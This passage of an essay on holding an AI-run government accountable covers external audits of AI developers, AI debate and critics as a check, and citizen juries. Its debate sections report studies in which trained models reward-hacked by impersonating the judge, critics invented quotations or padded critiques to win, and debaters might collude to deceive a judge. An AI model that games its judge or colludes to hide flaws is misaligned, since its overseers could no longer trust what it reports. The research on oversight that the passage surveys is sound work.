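| People and time | Six staff | Six staff for four months | Staff approved by OpenAI, for six weeks |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Limited access covering training, testing and internal use | A handful of models and their raw reasoning, selected tests, many past transcripts |
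| Publication | Its own conclusions; Anthropic can require redactions | Public reports, including the limits on its work | Its own report; OpenAI can request redactions, and nothing on models used only inside the company |

Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group. Von Arx says only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, its evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to others and that no standards for this kind of work exist yet.

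These details matter for auditing an AI government because an auditor who sees only what the government selects can easily miss an important fault. Employees can tell an auditor where to look. The timing of an audit also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research had an interest in this conclusion, since it was seeking a place inside a company at the time, but the point about timing is sound because an auditor who arrives after training may find a well-behaved system and never learn what behaviour the training rewarded.

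### Conclusions without the evidence

The public may see little of the evidence behind an expert audit. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first major report from inside the company, examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Most of the staff who worked on the assessment judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. The report states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

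METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely, reveal that redactions had taken place, and tell readers whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgment in interpreting and weighing that evidence.

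Redaction on this scale is not inevitable. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from an earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where noted.

Access also led to findings that outsiders could not have made. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version of the same report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two but considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was literally true, so a fact-checker without the private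 version would have found nothing wrong with it.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. After reviewing the same section of Anthropic's February report, METR (2026) expected the company to update the public version in the ways METR's updated review anticipated. METR had no legal power to demand a revision, so its influence came from access and publicity. Publicity would put less pressure on a government that citizens could not easily replace.

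### Who checks the experts

In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that relying on experts to check algorithms can create a new accountability problem. Most citizens cannot use the technical details a government discloses about an algorithm, so experts have to select, simplify and translate them. Those experts gain power over the public because they can emphasise some facts and leave out others. Officials often don't understand the systems either, and hire their experts from private AI developers, sometimes from the company that built the system being examined.

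Pamuk also objects that auditors have to decide what counts as fair or biased. An auditor may find that a benefit system refuses more valid claims from one region but pays out less to fraudsters there. Technical methods can't determine whether that is acceptable. Pamuk would make officials justify the whole system publicly, by standards that citizens have settled through politics. If parliament set a maximum difference in error rates between regions, auditors would only have to measure the actual difference, and voters could understand the result.

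There are fewer agreed standards for judging whether a powerful AI system is safe or has undisclosed aims. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because they do not make standardised claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a system would undermine human control. To develop those methods, other researchers need to see the evidence and argue about it. Heavy redaction therefore makes future audits harder to improve, in addition to hiding the basis for the current audit's conclusion.

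Auditors might also depend on the audited party for their tools. Nobody could read the reasoning behind 200,000 decisions unaided, so auditors would use AI systems to search the files. If the government supplied those systems, they could miss the same errors as the government's own, or the government could have trained them to overlook errors. Current evaluators are partly in this position. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts model access and usage from companies. OpenAI is covering the computing costs and supplying the devices for Transluce's pilot, though Transluce can bring some of its own tools.

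Caputo suggests that governments write audit rights into their contracts, keep the ability to switch suppliers, and develop their own AI for the most important public functions. For an AI government, developing its own AI would help only if the audit body also had its own computers and models that the government could not observe. Recording how often auditors overrule their AI tools would also be sensible. Caputo proposes this for officials who review AI recommendations, since a reviewer who never disagrees, or who approves files faster than anyone could read them, is probably not reviewing them.

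### How auditors become lenient

Auditors would rarely need a secret agreement to collude with an AI government. The Gujarat auditors had an obvious financial motive, but careers and friendships can have a similar effect. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. OpenAI's pilot includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cool-off periods.

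A company can also use access to reward an auditor. Gyges points out that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority at any time. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their six-week pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, and Transluce could lose that work if the relationship goes badly. This gives Transluce a motive to be lenient, but it isn't evidence that Transluce has been lenient, and METR published conclusions that were awkward for Anthropic while depending on Anthropic for access. An AI government would have more ways to put pressure on auditors than any company has. It might set the audit body's budget, and it would decide the auditors' tax bills, building permits and benefit claims.

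Several reforms would reduce these pressures, and each has a cost or a condition.

Central payment and random assignment have the strongest evidence. They remove the auditor's reason to please a customer, as long as the government controls neither the money nor the assignment. A law would also have to guarantee auditors access, so that the government could not shut them out in response to a harsh report.

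Rotation leaves less time for friendships but wastes expertise. For example, a team that needs a year to learn how the system works and moves on after three years spends a third of its time learning. Meanwhile, the government's system would accumulate experience with every team.

*Several competing bodies* could expose one another's mistakes, but only if the government cannot choose among them. Otherwise they would compete to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did. A better arrangement would give two bodies the same unredacted evidence and reward the one that finds a real fault the other missed. This would also reduce the harm from necessary secrecy, because a second team could recheck what the public cannot see. In a similar arrangement on a small scale, a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive Transluce's full findings. For a government, a court or an opposition-led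 parliamentary committee would be more independent.

*Back-checks* catch auditors who didn't do the work or reported it falsely. Planted errors can serve the same purpose where nobody knows the true answer in advance. Both methods work well for counting houses, reading files and rerunning software, and less well for judgments that competent experts disagree about.

### When the system knows more than its auditors

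These reforms all improve the auditors' motives, but they would not help honest hydrologists who could not follow the river model. If the AI government had found a new way to forecast floods, two independent teams with secure funding and full access might study it for months and still be unable to tell whether the 2% figure was sound.

Auditors who did not understand the model could still confirm that the river records were genuine, that the government had used the version of the model it claimed, and that it had fixed its criteria before comparing the towns. They could also run the model on past years left out of its training data and compare its forecasts with those of an older model that they did understand. If the two disagreed, the auditors could at least tell the public how much of the case for Denmouth depended on the new method.

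Caputo hopes that better tools for examining the inside of AI systems, and AI systems that check other AI systems, will eventually let auditors judge the substance of decisions too, but describes this as speculative. Until then, the law should let auditors report "could not verify" as well as pass or fail. Otherwise, a court applying deference to audit might presume that the flood decision was reasonable because the government had kept a complete dossier, even though no auditor could judge the forecast.

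## AI critics assigned to attack official rationales

Auditors who cannot follow the government's river model could ask another AI system, about as capable as the government's own, to look for mistakes and explain them in terms that people can check. The government would publish its rationale, and the critic would study it with access to the same evidence. The government would then answer the critic's objections, and a judge would decide whether the justification is sound. The judge might be an official, a panel of citizens or a weaker AI system.

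AI researchers call this arrangement debate. They usually compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues to a judge for one answer and nobody argues back. If an AI government published its reasons without facing a critic, its citizens would be in the judge's position.

### An exchange about the flood wall

Suppose the government's published rationale for moving €40 million from Carrow to Denmouth puts Denmouth's yearly flood risk at 2%, but the real risk is 0.4%. The critic receives the property register, the river records, the Flood Defence Act and a working copy of the river model. It accepts the number of homes, the legal power and the arithmetic, but objects to the 2% figure. It argues that the model uses water levels from before 2009, when engineers removed a weir that had held the river back just below the town.

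The government answers that the weir made no difference to floods, because high water would have flowed over it. The critic cites three periods of high flow since 2009. Each time, the water in Denmouth stood about 60 centimetres lower than it had during a similar flow before the weir was removed. The judge needs only six measurements to settle this point, not an understanding of the model, and an engineer can confirm where the gauge stands. If the measurements support the critic, the government has to redo its forecast. Denmouth loses its advantage once the risk there falls below about 0.47%, because new defences would then spare fewer than 29 homes a year.

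But the judge hears only about the flaws the critic raises. If €40 million would pay for only half a wall in Denmouth, a critic focused on the river might never mention the shortfall. A large decision may therefore need several critics with different specialities.

### Choosing and rewarding the critics

As with other verifiers, the inspectorate, not the AI government, should choose and pay the critics. It might give one critic less evidence than the others. *Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) describes a writing system in which one AI reviewer compares drafts with their sources, while another cannot open the sources and judges only the argument. Of the drafts it saw, the first reviewer classified 52% as fabricated. The system largely wrote this account of itself, and Waites ran no controlled comparison, so the paper is weak evidence that giving reviewers different access works. But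 a critic that saw only the published rationale could at least report where a citizen would be unable to follow it.

A critic's rewards seem to matter more than its instructions. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained one model to play two roles on mathematics problems. The solver wrote a solution, and the critic argued against it before a weaker AI judge. The two roles divided a fixed reward in proportion to the judge's eight votes, so a solver that won six votes received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25.

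The critic's usual instructions were to confirm correct solutions and object only to serious flaws. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, when it behaved just like a critic instructed to argue against every solution. Some of its objections identified steps the solver had skipped, while others were quibbles, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. When the judge was even weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the solver of misreading the question.

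Rewarding critics for being right rather than for winning would remove the incentive to invent flaws, but it works only for files whose answers somebody already knows, such as the inspectorate's test files. Kenton and colleagues tried something similar with an answer key. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned to do so accurately, but when the reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, the critic improved only slowly. A critic could therefore detect a bad forecast and still fail to persuade anyone.

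The inspectorate would also have to decide whether critics may concede. If critics had to object to all 200,000 benefit decisions a year, judges would soon ignore them. Letting critics concede would save most of that work but could let bad decisions through. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), critics could choose whether to agree with an answer, and their mistakes were mostly approving wrong answers rather than inventing objections.

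For benefit claims, the inspectorate could let the critic concede that a rationale is sound, then withhold payment if a later check found a flaw in a file it had approved. For a flood decision, demanding the strongest available objection makes more sense, because an unnecessary hearing costs little compared with a wasted €40 million. Forced objections to sound rationales may also be less convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found that AI debaters argued more persuasively for positions they already held, but the questions were subjective and the judge was another AI system.

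### Why one flawed step can be enough

*AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. If an argument reaches a false conclusion, it must contain a false premise or a bad step. An opponent who knows where the mistake is can point to it, and the judge can check it without following the rest of the argument. In one of the paper's demonstrations, which Waites recounts, a simple program recognised handwritten digits from six pixels with 59.4% accuracy. When two debating programs chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%.

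They also proved that perfect debaters could help a judge limited to quick calculations settle any problem in a class called PSPACE. A computer can solve these problems with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, but such a judge is very unlikely to be able to solve many of them alone.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of the debate the judge has to read. Their method, which they call cross-examination, would work like this for a government's calculation:

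1. The government writes down the result of every elementary step.
2. The critic either accepts the calculation or names one step whose result does not follow from its inputs.
3. The judge reads the number of that step, its stated result and its two inputs, and checks whether the result follows.

If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge reads at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits (single 0s or 1s). For a calculation with 1,048,576 steps, that is 20 bits to identify the disputed step and 3 to check it. Doubling the length of the calculation adds one bit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that any problem that debate can settle efficiently can be settled by a judge who reads similarly few bits.

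Those 23 bits depend on strong assumptions. The debaters in the proof have unlimited computing power, so the critic always finds the false step if there is one. Each step is so simple that the judge cannot get it wrong, whereas a step in a flood rationale might be a judgment call such as "this river resembles that one". The government would also have to publish every step, because a critic can't point to a mistake in a step left out of a summary.

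### Flaws that nobody can find

Real critics have limited computing power, and in 2020 Beth Barnes described how this can make debate fail. In an "obfuscated argument", a flaw exists but neither side can locate it. Suppose the government builds its flood forecast from 10,000 small estimates of rainfall and soil conditions, and 20 bad ones push the risk from 0.4% to 2%. A critic might have good reason to think the total is too high but be unable to tell which estimates are wrong. If it challenged one at random, it would choose a sound one 499 times out of 500, and the judge would see the same failed objection as if the forecast were correct.

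Prover-estimator debate, a method from 2025, avoids this problem in some cases. One AI system, the prover, divides its claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability instead of having to find the false one, and the prover has to show where a probability is too high or too low. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the method works only if small errors in the smaller claims do not overturn the conclusion. Its guarantee also holds only on average across many questions, so it could fail on a particular flood decision. The honest side always has a winning strategy against a dishonest opponent, but that strategy may depend on the opponent's in complicated ways, which makes it hard to train for.

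Li and colleagues designed a simpler method for the same class of problems, with a guarantee for each question. Suppose the government defends its forecasting technique by saying that most of the 99 relevant studies support it, and lists 66 that do. If the claim is false, no more than 49 studies really support it, so at least 17 of the 66 listed studies must be wrong or misreported. A critic that examines one of the 66 at random has about a 26% chance of finding a bad one, and a critic that examines ten has about a 96% chance.

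If the government listed only 50 supporting studies, one bad study would eliminate its majority, and the critic might have to examine all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, the critic can win by objecting that the argument is too fragile. This forces the government to offer arguments that can survive a few errors. Li and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgments as answers it can request but not analyse.

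Many official justifications would be hard to defend under the rule because they depend on every link being sound. The flood rationale needs the right number of homes, a correct forecast, a legal power and enough money to finish the wall. The critic can check every link when there are only four or five, but with 5,000 necessary links, the government would lose on fragility even if all of them were sound.

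### Experiments with human judges

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked each to choose between a true and a false statement about scientific and technological developments that few laypeople know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. In the basic debate condition, participants chose again after reading an exchange in which two AI systems each defended one of the statements, in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy condition, they questioned a single AI system that argued for one of the statements, which was false half the time.

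Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested people who already had strong opinions. Their 68 judges assessed claims about COVID-19, such as how well cloth masks work. Half of the judges held mainstream views about the disease, and half were sceptical of those views. The AI debaters could cite scientific sources, and the judges could question the debaters.

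| Experiment | Arrangement | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| | Group votes weighted by confidence, after debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

Debate helped in both experiments and consultancy did not. The gain in Carro's experiment looks larger partly because the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would produce. Its final score of 57.6% was less impressive, because a group of roughly 90 people would score at least that high by guessing about one time in eleven.

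Both of Carro's debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, so neither side was more skilled. That makes the experiment a fair test of whether the truth is easier to defend, but it provides little evidence about a critic that is weaker than the government AI it faces or comes from a different developer.

The group votes were simulated by reanalyzing individual answers that Carro's team had already collected, with each answer counted in proportion to the person's stated confidence. Confidence was a useful signal, since judgments rated at 85 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 75% of the time, though these were only about 28% of all judgments. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

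In Rahman's results, only 49.3% of judges who began with the right answer still had it after an unopposed consultant argued for the wrong one. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancy sessions turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates. Sceptical judges also did better with debate than with consultancy (69.0% against 64.3%), but that difference could be due to chance.

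### Experiments with AI judges

People could not judge 200,000 debates a year, so a government would want AI judges for benefit claims. The evidence that debate helps AI judges is mixed. In Carro's experiments, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance. In most settings, the AI judges showed no gain comparable to that of human judges. The larger models' training data probably included many of the facts, so debate had less to add.

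Panels of AI judges did not solve the problem, and increasing the number of judges from three to seven brought no reliable improvement. In three-judge panels of copies of one model, outnumbered judges who were right switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those who were wrong switched to the right one only 17.7% of the time. This pattern reversed in panels of different models, and discussion raised the accuracy of seven-judge panels of this kind from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges in these mixed panels also had different invented personalities, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

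Elasky and colleagues propose an explanation for why a critic helps some AI judges but not others. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with the stronger model as debater and the weaker one as judge. Debate beat consultancy in three pairs, by 7 to 16 points on a measure that gives equal weight to right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving fewer wrong answers. Debate made no difference in the other two pairs.

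In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the unsuccessful pairs, the critic had no such advantage and the judge often just summarised the critique. Without a critic, one of these judges checked the answer for itself in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that researchers reviewed, but with a critic it did so in only 16% to 31%. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but a government could check for both conditions before relying on an AI judge. It could also keep the procedure short, because further replies added little to the benefit of a single critique.

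A bigger gap in ability makes the judge's job harder. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how often weaker AI systems would successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. It measured the gap in general ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage expects to take about 91% of the points. At a 400-point gap, oversight through debate succeeded 51.7% of the time. In the other three games, which involved hidden roles, sabotaged code and an AI system trying to escape, oversight succeeded 13.5% of the time or less. All four rates fell further as the overseen system became stronger.

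### What 60% accuracy would mean for a government

Suppose that 5% of the 200,000 benefit justifications are unsound, and that a judge who has heard from a critic is right 60% of the time about both sound and unsound ones. The judge would reject 6,000 of the 10,000 unsound justifications and accept the other 4,000, but would also reject 76,000 of the 190,000 sound ones. Only about one rejection in 14 would be correct. If the government reviewed all 82,000 rejected justifications, it would find 6,000 unsound ones, while reviewing 82,000 at random would find about 4,100.

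For a single flood decision, a favourable verdict from the same judge would raise the probability that the rationale is sound from 50% to 60%, which is weak support for moving €40 million. The critic's objection could be more useful than the verdict, because once the critic has published its six water levels, any engineer can compare them, whether or not they convinced the judge.

These calculations are only a rough guide because the researchers chose questions that people found difficult. Ordinary benefit claims might be easier to judge, but a government far more capable than its critics might be harder to catch. Judges who heard the debaters cite scientific sources also reached 70%, and critics of an AI government would have evidence to cite too.

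A more basic limitation is that all these percentages come from questions with known answers, while a policy rationale also weighs values. A critic could point out that the flood rationale leaves out elderly residents, or that the government kept a similar promise to another town last year, and a judge could check both points. But there is no known answer for how much weight each point deserves, so experiments of this kind can't measure whether debate improves the weighing.

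In *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out that experiments rarely test whether judges reject a bad answer for the right reason. This matters because a government has to know what to correct. They also warn that debate could favour the answer that is easiest to defend over the most accurate one, particularly where a system recognises patterns it can't put into words. An AI government that expected to face critics might choose a wall that is easier to argue for over one that would protect more homes.

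### The judge at the end of the chain

Debate reduces how much the final judge has to know, but people still have to trust that judge's decision, and both sides have a reason to exploit the judge's weaknesses.

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) measured some of these weaknesses. They wrote debates about detective stories in which one AI system accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In most versions, one side used extra length, jargon, logical fallacies, or an early claim meant to anchor the reader's judgment. Each of 369 people judged one debate. These tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. The experiment was too small to confirm an effect for any one trick. Liu's team kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at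 least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric might have less effect.

Speaking order mattered even more. Judges identified the culprit 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so the first speaker won about six times in ten. An AI government would normally speak first because it publishes the rationale that the critic attacks. Carro and colleagues cite evidence that order can also favour the second speaker, so they had both debaters write at the same time. A government and its critic could submit sealed summaries of the dispute, which the judge would read in random order.

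Training judges to recognise tricks might help. Only 30% of Liu's participants could tell which side had used a trick, but they ruled for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Participants who explained their verdict by pointing to physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the rest. They may have just been better judges, and nobody has tested whether telling the others to concentrate on physical evidence would improve their verdicts.

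AI models can learn to exploit an AI judge's weaknesses during training. A solver that Kenton's team trained without a critic learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and it was doing so in almost every answer by 60% of the way through training. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and raised the solver's peak accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%, not far below the 77.3% it reached when trained with an answer key.

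However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, whether the solution was right or wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless designers restrict them. They have tested their remedy only in mathematics, where persuasive nonsense is easier to expose than in a dispute about flood policy.

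Misjudged debates do more damage when the government's system is also trained on the verdicts. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) constructs problems on which the best learner makes *d* mistakes if the judge is always right, but a number proportional to *d* × *k* if the judge gets *k* debates wrong. If *d* is 10, each misjudged debate can cause several further mistakes. These are worst cases, but they are a reason not to train the system on every verdict.

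The inspectorate could also test judges with its planted errors, and replace those who did little better than chance or favoured the longer argument. Like the earlier tests, these couldn't include rhetorical tricks that nobody has seen.

### When the critic does not try to win

All the theoretical guarantees assume the critic tries to win. In cross-examination, for example, the judge checks only the step the critic names. If the critic deliberately names a sound step, the judge will confirm it and approve a false conclusion. In the flood case, a colluding critic could argue fiercely about the number of homes, lose, and never mention the weir. The public would see a vigorous debate and might trust the decision more than if there had been no critic.

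Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might collaborate to deceive the judge, but their experiments left this possibility out. Under Drexler's conditions, two debaters can also agree more easily than a larger group could. Lechner found that on some problems, debaters who oppose each other never learn to give correct answers, while debaters who cooperate do so after a few mistakes. This may tempt designers to let the government and its critic cooperate, but a judge could hardly distinguish that from collusion.

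**Rival developers** could supply the critics, since a company that hoped to replace the government's supplier would profit from exposing that supplier's mistakes. But leading models from different companies share many errors, so a rival's critic could miss a flaw even if the rival wanted to find it. The critic could also fall behind the government's system. In preliminary experiments, Kenton's team used a fixed critic that did not train alongside the solver, and the results were no better than with no critic. A rival's critic would probably need regular practice against the government's current system, and the law would have to guarantee access to that system.

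**Open entry** would let anyone run a critic, including newspapers, opposition parties and the town of Carrow. A colluding government would then have to win over every critic that might notice the flaw. Carrow would have a strong motive to study the river records. A person who has lost a benefit has as strong a motive but may not be able to pay for a critic. Perhaps nobody would have a reason to challenge a benefit that the government wrongly granted. Benefit files are also private, so the public could not have the equal access that debate requires. Each extra critic can also raise false objections, which take up the judge's time.

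**Bounties** would pay critics for each flaw they prove, and a deposit that critics forfeit when they lose would discourage false objections. How well this works depends on the judge. Suppose a critic spends €5 examining each benefit file and finds one real flaw in every 40 files, so each flaw costs €200 to find. The bounty has to be more than €200, because the judge will sometimes reject a real flaw, and the deposit has to be large enough that inventing a flaw doesn't pay.

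| Judge is right | Smallest workable bounty | Deposit |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | €225 | €25 |
| 60% of the time | €600 | €400 |
| 50% of the time | None works | None works |

If a judge is right 60% of the time, a critic that has found a real flaw still has a 40% chance of losing €400, and only well-funded critics could take that risk repeatedly. Bounties would therefore work best for flaws that a judge can confirm almost every time, such as a miscounted street, a misquoted statute or a citation to a study that doesn't exist. They would do much less to expose flaws that are harder to confirm, such as a bad flood forecast.

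## Citizen assemblies and juries

If critics and auditors never agreed on the flood risk in Denmouth, someone would have to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to move €40 million, and whether protecting more homes is worth breaking a promise to Carrow. The law could give those decisions to citizens chosen by lottery, a method called sortition. An assembly of 100 or more might set a general policy, such as how much weight old promises deserve, while a jury of one or two dozen would decide a single case.

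### From the lottery to the verdict

A jury on the flood decision might work like this:

1. A body independent of the AI government writes to several thousand randomly chosen addresses. From the people who accept, a second lottery picks 24 who match the population in age, sex, education and region.
2. The jurors receive the government's rationale, the critic's objections and the auditors' report.
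3. They question witnesses for the government, witnesses against it and neutral experts.
4. They discuss the case in small groups, with facilitators who keep the discussion fair, and vote in secret.
5. They publish the verdict, the vote count and their reasons.

In spring 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked a civic assembly of residents how the county should use AI. The organisers posted 15,000 letters, and members worked for about 40 hours, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that 29 members met over three weekends, received $500 each and passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. A proposal that AI should help employees but not replace whole departments got 79%, one vote short of 80% if all 29 voted. In Switzerland, the Federal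 Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses for an assembly on AI, whose 40 members made 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*.

These verdicts were only advice. The Snohomish council had promised to receive the proposals and respond, and *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly’s work on AI* (Richmond, 2026) reports that it recognised the work in July. Councillors who ignore such advice can lose votes, but an AI government might face no similar loss. A jury that rejected the flood rationale would therefore need at least the power to freeze the money until the government produced a better one.

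### Questions that suit a panel of citizens

Juries work particularly well when a question involves a trade-off between values, according to *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021). The study used two British juries of 18 people, each of which met for five days in 2019. The jurors considered whether AI systems should explain their decisions even if that makes the decisions less accurate. In each of four scenarios, they chose between three imaginary systems.

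| Scenario | Full explanation, less accurate than experts | Partial explanation, as accurate as experts | No explanation, more accurate than experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 votes | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

One group compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where people only need to know that they have won. But jurors thought a rejected job applicant could learn from an explanation, and that explanations would help people find bias in criminal justice. According to a summary from HeRC, a health research centre, most jurors saw no general need to explain automated decisions where people would not usually explain human ones.

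An AI government would face the same trade-off whenever a rule that people could understand made its decisions less accurate. No expert can say how many extra mistakes are worth accepting for an explanation, so a panel's answer is as good as any. When the Snohomish assembly debated a similar question, one group proposed that the county stop using any AI system that an audit found wrong more than 15% of the time, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. For 200,000 benefit claims a year, those limits would allow 30,000 and 10,000 wrong decisions. Once citizens had chosen a limit, auditors could check whether the government kept to it.

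A panel can also decide whether the government has met its burden of proof. Suppose hydrologists agree that the critic's water levels make the 2% figure doubtful, but can't agree on a better one. They have no special training in deciding how much doubt is tolerable when a mistake would waste €40 million. Criminal juries already make this kind of judgment when they decide whether the evidence leaves a reasonable doubt, though few jurors could carry out a DNA test.

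Citizens are poorly placed to judge the river model itself or to find one bad inference among thousands. Panels would also have to concentrate on general rules and a few large decisions, because giving each of the 200,000 benefit claims a jury of 18 would take 3.6 million jurors a year.

The British votes also show how much a verdict can depend on the details of the process. The two health scenarios included the views of a patient awaiting a kidney and a worker who supports stroke patients, while the witnesses for the other two were people who might use the systems, such as recruiters. This could explain part of the difference in votes between the scenarios. The two juries saw the same materials but disagreed about job applicants, which a government holding only one jury would not have discovered. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the partial explanation, while the Manchester jurors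 split equally between the three systems.

### Hanson's justification court

The economist Robin Hanson has proposed paying people to write better official justifications and letting juries choose between them. His scheme, in *Explainable Governance*, begins with an estimate of the annual value of good policy in each area of government.

1. Each policy has an official justification with an author, who receives a small share of that value, perhaps 1%, for as long as the justification stands.
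2. Anyone can challenge the author by writing a rival justification and paying for a jury trial, where both sides can argue beyond what they have written.
3. If the jurors prefer the rival text, it becomes official and its author receives the payments.
4. A challenger can also write a justification for only part of a policy, or replace several inconsistent justifications with a single coherent one.
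5. In a second stage of the scheme, challengers can propose new policies along with justifications for them, and juries can adopt both.

Suppose good flood policy for Carrow and Denmouth is worth €2 million a year, so its author earns €20,000 a year, and a trial costs €15,000. A hydrologist with a 60% chance of winning who expects her text to stand for three years can expect to receive €36,000, so the challenge is worth making. For a single benefit claim worth €8,000 a year, the author would earn only €80, and nobody would pay for a trial. But if the rule for all claimants with back injuries were worth €20 million a year, its author would earn €200,000 a year. The scheme would therefore attract challenges to general rules and large decisions, which are also the cases juries have time for.

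The first stage has a serious weakness as a check on an AI government. Suppose the hydrologist finds that the real risk in Denmouth is 0.4%. She can't stop the wall, because the policy is fixed. She can only offer a better argument for building it, so the money goes to whoever best defends a bad decision. The winning author may also not know why the government chose Denmouth. The court would therefore test whether jurors find a justification sound, but not whether it was the government's real reason.

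In the second stage, she could propose leaving the money in Carrow, which would keep the promise and spare 29 homes a year instead of 25. This stage is a much stronger check, but it transfers the final decision from the AI government to juries. Hanson acknowledges that policies might then look better to ordinary citizens and worse to the elites who would otherwise decide. If the AI government did understand rivers better than anyone else, juries would overturn some good policies.

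### Whether juries reward persuasive reasons over true ones

In a comment on *Explainable Governance*, a reader objects that an interest group with clever arguments could fool a jury more easily than it could fool a legislator who has dealt with the group for years. The reader cites the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels on fluoridating drinking water in American cities. Officials who could decide without a referendum overwhelmingly adopted fluoridation, but voters rejected it in 60% of referendums, after campaigns in which many could not tell experts from cranks. The reader admits that jurors might do better than voters because they have to concentrate on one issue. The fluoride votes are therefore weak evidence about jurors who spend a week questioning witnesses.

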